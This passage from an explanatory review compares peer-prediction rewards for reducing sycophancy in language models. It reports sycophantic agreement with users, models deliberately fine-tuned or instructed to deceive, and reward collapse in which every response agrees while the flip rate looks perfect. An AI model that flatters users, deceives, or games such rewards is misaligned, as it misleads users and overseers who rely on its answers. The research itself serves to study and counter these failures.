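|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | No | −19.0 | −18.5 | +13 |
| Information score only | No | +24.5 | −24.0 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | No | −13.6 | −20.9 | +11 |
| Robust BTS | No | +11.3 | +0.5 | −13 |
| Robust BTS, fixed budget | No | +0.2 | −3.6 | −5 |
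| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15.0 | −24.0 | +14 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | −18.0 | −21.9 | +17 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | −23.0 | −24.6 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | −21.0 | −7.6 | +19 |
| SMART | Yes | −5.8 | −14.7 | 0 |

In theory, the information score separates honest answers from copied ones. But training on that score alone reduced accuracy under the training prompt to 49%, both with and without the user's statement. A model that gave the same answer to every question in a balanced set would do about as well. The flip rate was zero, so a developer who tracked only flips would have seen a perfect result.

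The formula explains the collapse. Responses that give the same answer receive the same information score, whatever they forecast, so training with this score alone never corrects the forecasts. Once an answer is more common than forecast, training makes it more common still, widening the gap between its actual and forecast frequency until every response agrees. The prediction score counteracts this by pulling the forecasts towards the group's actual answers.

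It is harder to explain why the prediction score works on its own, because that score does not depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two guesses. The model reads in its training prompt that it will earn a reward for an answer that is more common than expected, and this may have an effect even when the actual reward does not depend on the answer. Alternatively, responses that give the majority answer may also contain better forecasts, so rewarding the forecast would indirectly reinforce the majority answer.

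If the second guess is right, the main result may have a simpler explanation. SmolLM3 was right on 80% of the test questions despite the user's statement, so the majority answer in a group was probably right more often than not. If so, any reward that strengthened majority answers would have raised accuracy and reduced flips. Rewarding the majority answer directly is an existing method for improving reasoning, but the researchers did not compare BTS with it, so we can't tell whether BTS adds anything to majority voting here.

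The failure of Robust BTS counts somewhat against this account, since it also rewards matching peers. It even has the better theoretical guarantee, because it doesn't need a large group. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a mechanism needs to give higher rewards for rarer answers, which BTS and Peer Truth Serum do and Robust BTS does not. They also point out that Robust BTS could have failed because its reward is much noisier, since it scores each response against just two others, while BTS uses all 64. Either explanation fits the results, which cover four mechanisms on one dataset.

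### The price of doing without labels

Fine-tuning on synthetic data gave the best results in the table. This method adds made-up user opinions to questions and always trains the model to give the correct answer. It cut the flip rate to 1%, compared with 4% for BTS, although the researchers did not test whether that difference was significant. Pinpoint tuning, which adjusts only the 32 attention heads most responsible for sycophancy, reached 3% but transferred badly. Under the other prompt, accuracy when the user's statement was included fell by 12 points. SMART, which trains on reasoning paths found by search, had the weakest effect of the three under the default prompt.

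BTS needed about 80 times as much computation as either synthetic data or pinpoint tuning. GRPO with an ordinary correctness reward needed nearly three quarters as much as BTS, so most of the extra computation comes from writing 64 responses to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore recommend their method where computing power is plentiful and labels are scarce.

Labels were readily available for these questions. Even without them, SmolLM3's answers with no user present were 97% correct and could have served as training targets. When nobody knows the answer, which is the harder case, BTS still produces a reward, but it pushes the model towards what it already believes. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if that belief is wrong, the reward preserves the error.

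### When the whole group moves towards the user

The theory assumes that a response is either honest or a copy. This is doubtful for a language model, because the model generates all 64 responses from the same user message. The message may change which claims the model treats as plausible, so that it reasons its way to the user's view separately in each response. Under the theory, this agreement then counts as honest opinion.

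In the earlier example, 70% of the group gave the user's answer because half the responses were copying. The group could look the same if nobody copied but the user's message had raised the share of honest responses favouring that answer to 70%. The reward depends only on the answers and forecasts, so if the forecasts were also the same, the reward would be identical in both cases.

A group that has moved towards the user can even earn a reward for it. Suppose 70% of responses agree with the user and every response forecast 55%. The information scores are

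agreeing: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.55) = 0.24

disagreeing: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.45) = −0.41

The prediction score subtracts 0.05 from both. Training therefore reinforces agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. A forecast of 80% would have reinforced disagreement instead. With a forecast of 70%, every response would have scored zero, and the shift towards the user would have stayed the same.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small forecasting errors matter more. After the division, each agreeing response in the example receives +0.65 and each disagreeing one −1.53. When all the forecasts are the same, these figures depend only on the 70–30 split, so a forecast of 69% would push the model towards agreeing with the user as strongly as a forecast of 55%.

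Such groups did occur in training. In three sampled responses to the question about Mongolia, the model answered "false", in line with the user, while forecasting that between 50% and 95% of people would say "true". If enough of a group answers like this, the user's answer is far more common than forecast and earns a high score. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this early in training, before the forecasts had adjusted to the group. Four of their five runs with BTS rewards showed a temporary rise in sycophancy, but they did only one run of each kind, so they can't rule out chance.

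In another reported group, 62 of 64 responses rejected a stereotype about the people of Cape Verde. One of these responses included a forecast that 57% of people would accept the stereotype, and another included a forecast of 60%. If the other forecasts were similar, responses that rejected the stereotype received an information score of about 0.86. The group was right to reject it, but 62 responses accepting it would have received the same score if the forecasts had underestimated acceptance by the same amount.

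Scoring each answer against responses written without the user's message would remove the shared influence, but it would also discourage the model from learning from a user who is right.

### Mutual prediction between models

In a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Qiu and colleagues reward a participant model when its answer helps another model, the expert, predict a second participant's answer. The expert scores the whole response, typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, not just the final answer.

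Their training experiment repaired a model that the researchers had deliberately damaged:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of Llama, one of them under instructions to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects.
3. SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of Llama's size, served as the expert and scored the answers.
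4. The researchers trained the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one, using 120,000 such pairs.

The model regained most of the lost accuracy. It recovered less when the researchers replaced the peer-prediction scores with direct quality ratings, even from a rating model with seven billion parameters. A Llama model without the deceptive fine-tuning hardly changed. The method therefore undid damage from training on false answers, which is not the same as making a normal model less sycophantic.

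Peer prediction detected deception best when the expert was weak. Direct ratings did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the rater's size, while peer prediction still worked at a hundredfold size difference. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can predict the second participant's answer unaided, so the first participant's honesty has little effect on the prediction, whereas a weak expert depends on the first participant's help. The pattern is irregular, though. An honest Qwen2.5-3B outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 80% of questions with SmolLM-360M as the expert, but an honest Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 44% with Qwen2.5-3B as the expert.

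For a dispute over facts, it matters more whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Within mathematics and physics, subjects where models were more accurate had higher average scores (correlations of 0.80 and 0.75), but there was almost no correlation in the humanities (0.02) and a negative one in general knowledge (−0.56). Many tests of sycophancy, including the one by Mytsyk and colleagues, rely heavily on general knowledge.

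Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a single participant who deceives while the others are honest. The researchers also ran experiments in which they instructed one, two or three of the four participants to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Even then, a deceptive participant would generally have scored higher if it alone had switched to honesty.

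A user's message can create such a majority without any instruction to deceive, because every copy of the model receives it. None of these experiments included such a message.

### Peer elicitation games

Chen and colleagues use peer prediction to improve answers without changing any model's parameters. One model writes answers, and three others judge whether each is correct. The judges receive the determinant rewards described earlier, under which honesty is best whatever the other judges do. An algorithm adjusts each judge's probabilities of labelling an answer "correct" or "incorrect" to raise its reward, over ten rounds on a batch of eight questions. The judges' majority vote decides the final verdict.

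On MMLU, this raised the majority's accuracy to 71%, from about 60% with the best competing method. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, it rose from 78% to 87%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, it rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The judges' accuracies on MMLU also converged, from 63%, 46% and 42% before the game to between 68% and 69% after it. All three ended above the best starting score, so they did more than imitate the strongest judge. But the rewards depend only on the judges' reports, so an error that all three share can persist. The guarantee assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models run separately, but models trained on similar text can share misconceptions without communicating. A user's claim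 shown to all three would be another common source of error, but the experiments included no such claim.

### When models share their errors

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling many answers and combining them as in a poll improves truthfulness. Across five benchmarks, even 25 times the computation of a single answer brought no consistent gain in accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026), apparently a later version of the same study, explains that the models often agree because they are making the same mistakes. When they do, taking the most common answer makes a shared misconception look better supported than it is.

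Discussion between models doesn't reliably correct their errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) examined groups of open models with up to nine billion parameters that exchanged views on factual claims. Some groups confidently agreed on false claims, and which models talked to each other had little effect on what a group concluded.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite the polling result as a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement. That helps when the model's forecasts overestimate how common a misconception is. For example, if most responses say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the forecasts put that share even higher, "Canberra" is surprisingly common and earns the higher score. If the forecasts put the share too low, Bayesian truth serum (BTS) rewards "Sydney", just as a poll would.

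Consensus can work well when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several different models chose among 12 candidate answers from one strong model, mostly to reasoning problems. On one benchmark, their consensus was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most frequent answer. The study attributes the gain to the models' errors being less correlated, an advantage that a group of 64 responses from one model lacks.

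*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested a method that gives less weight to agents whose answers are correlated, such as those built on the same base model. The method beat majority voting on MMLU when the largest correlated group was weaker than the other agents, and lost to it when that group was the strongest. The researchers found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without knowing the correct answers. Using just twenty labelled questions to pick the single best agent beat every method of combining answers that they tried.
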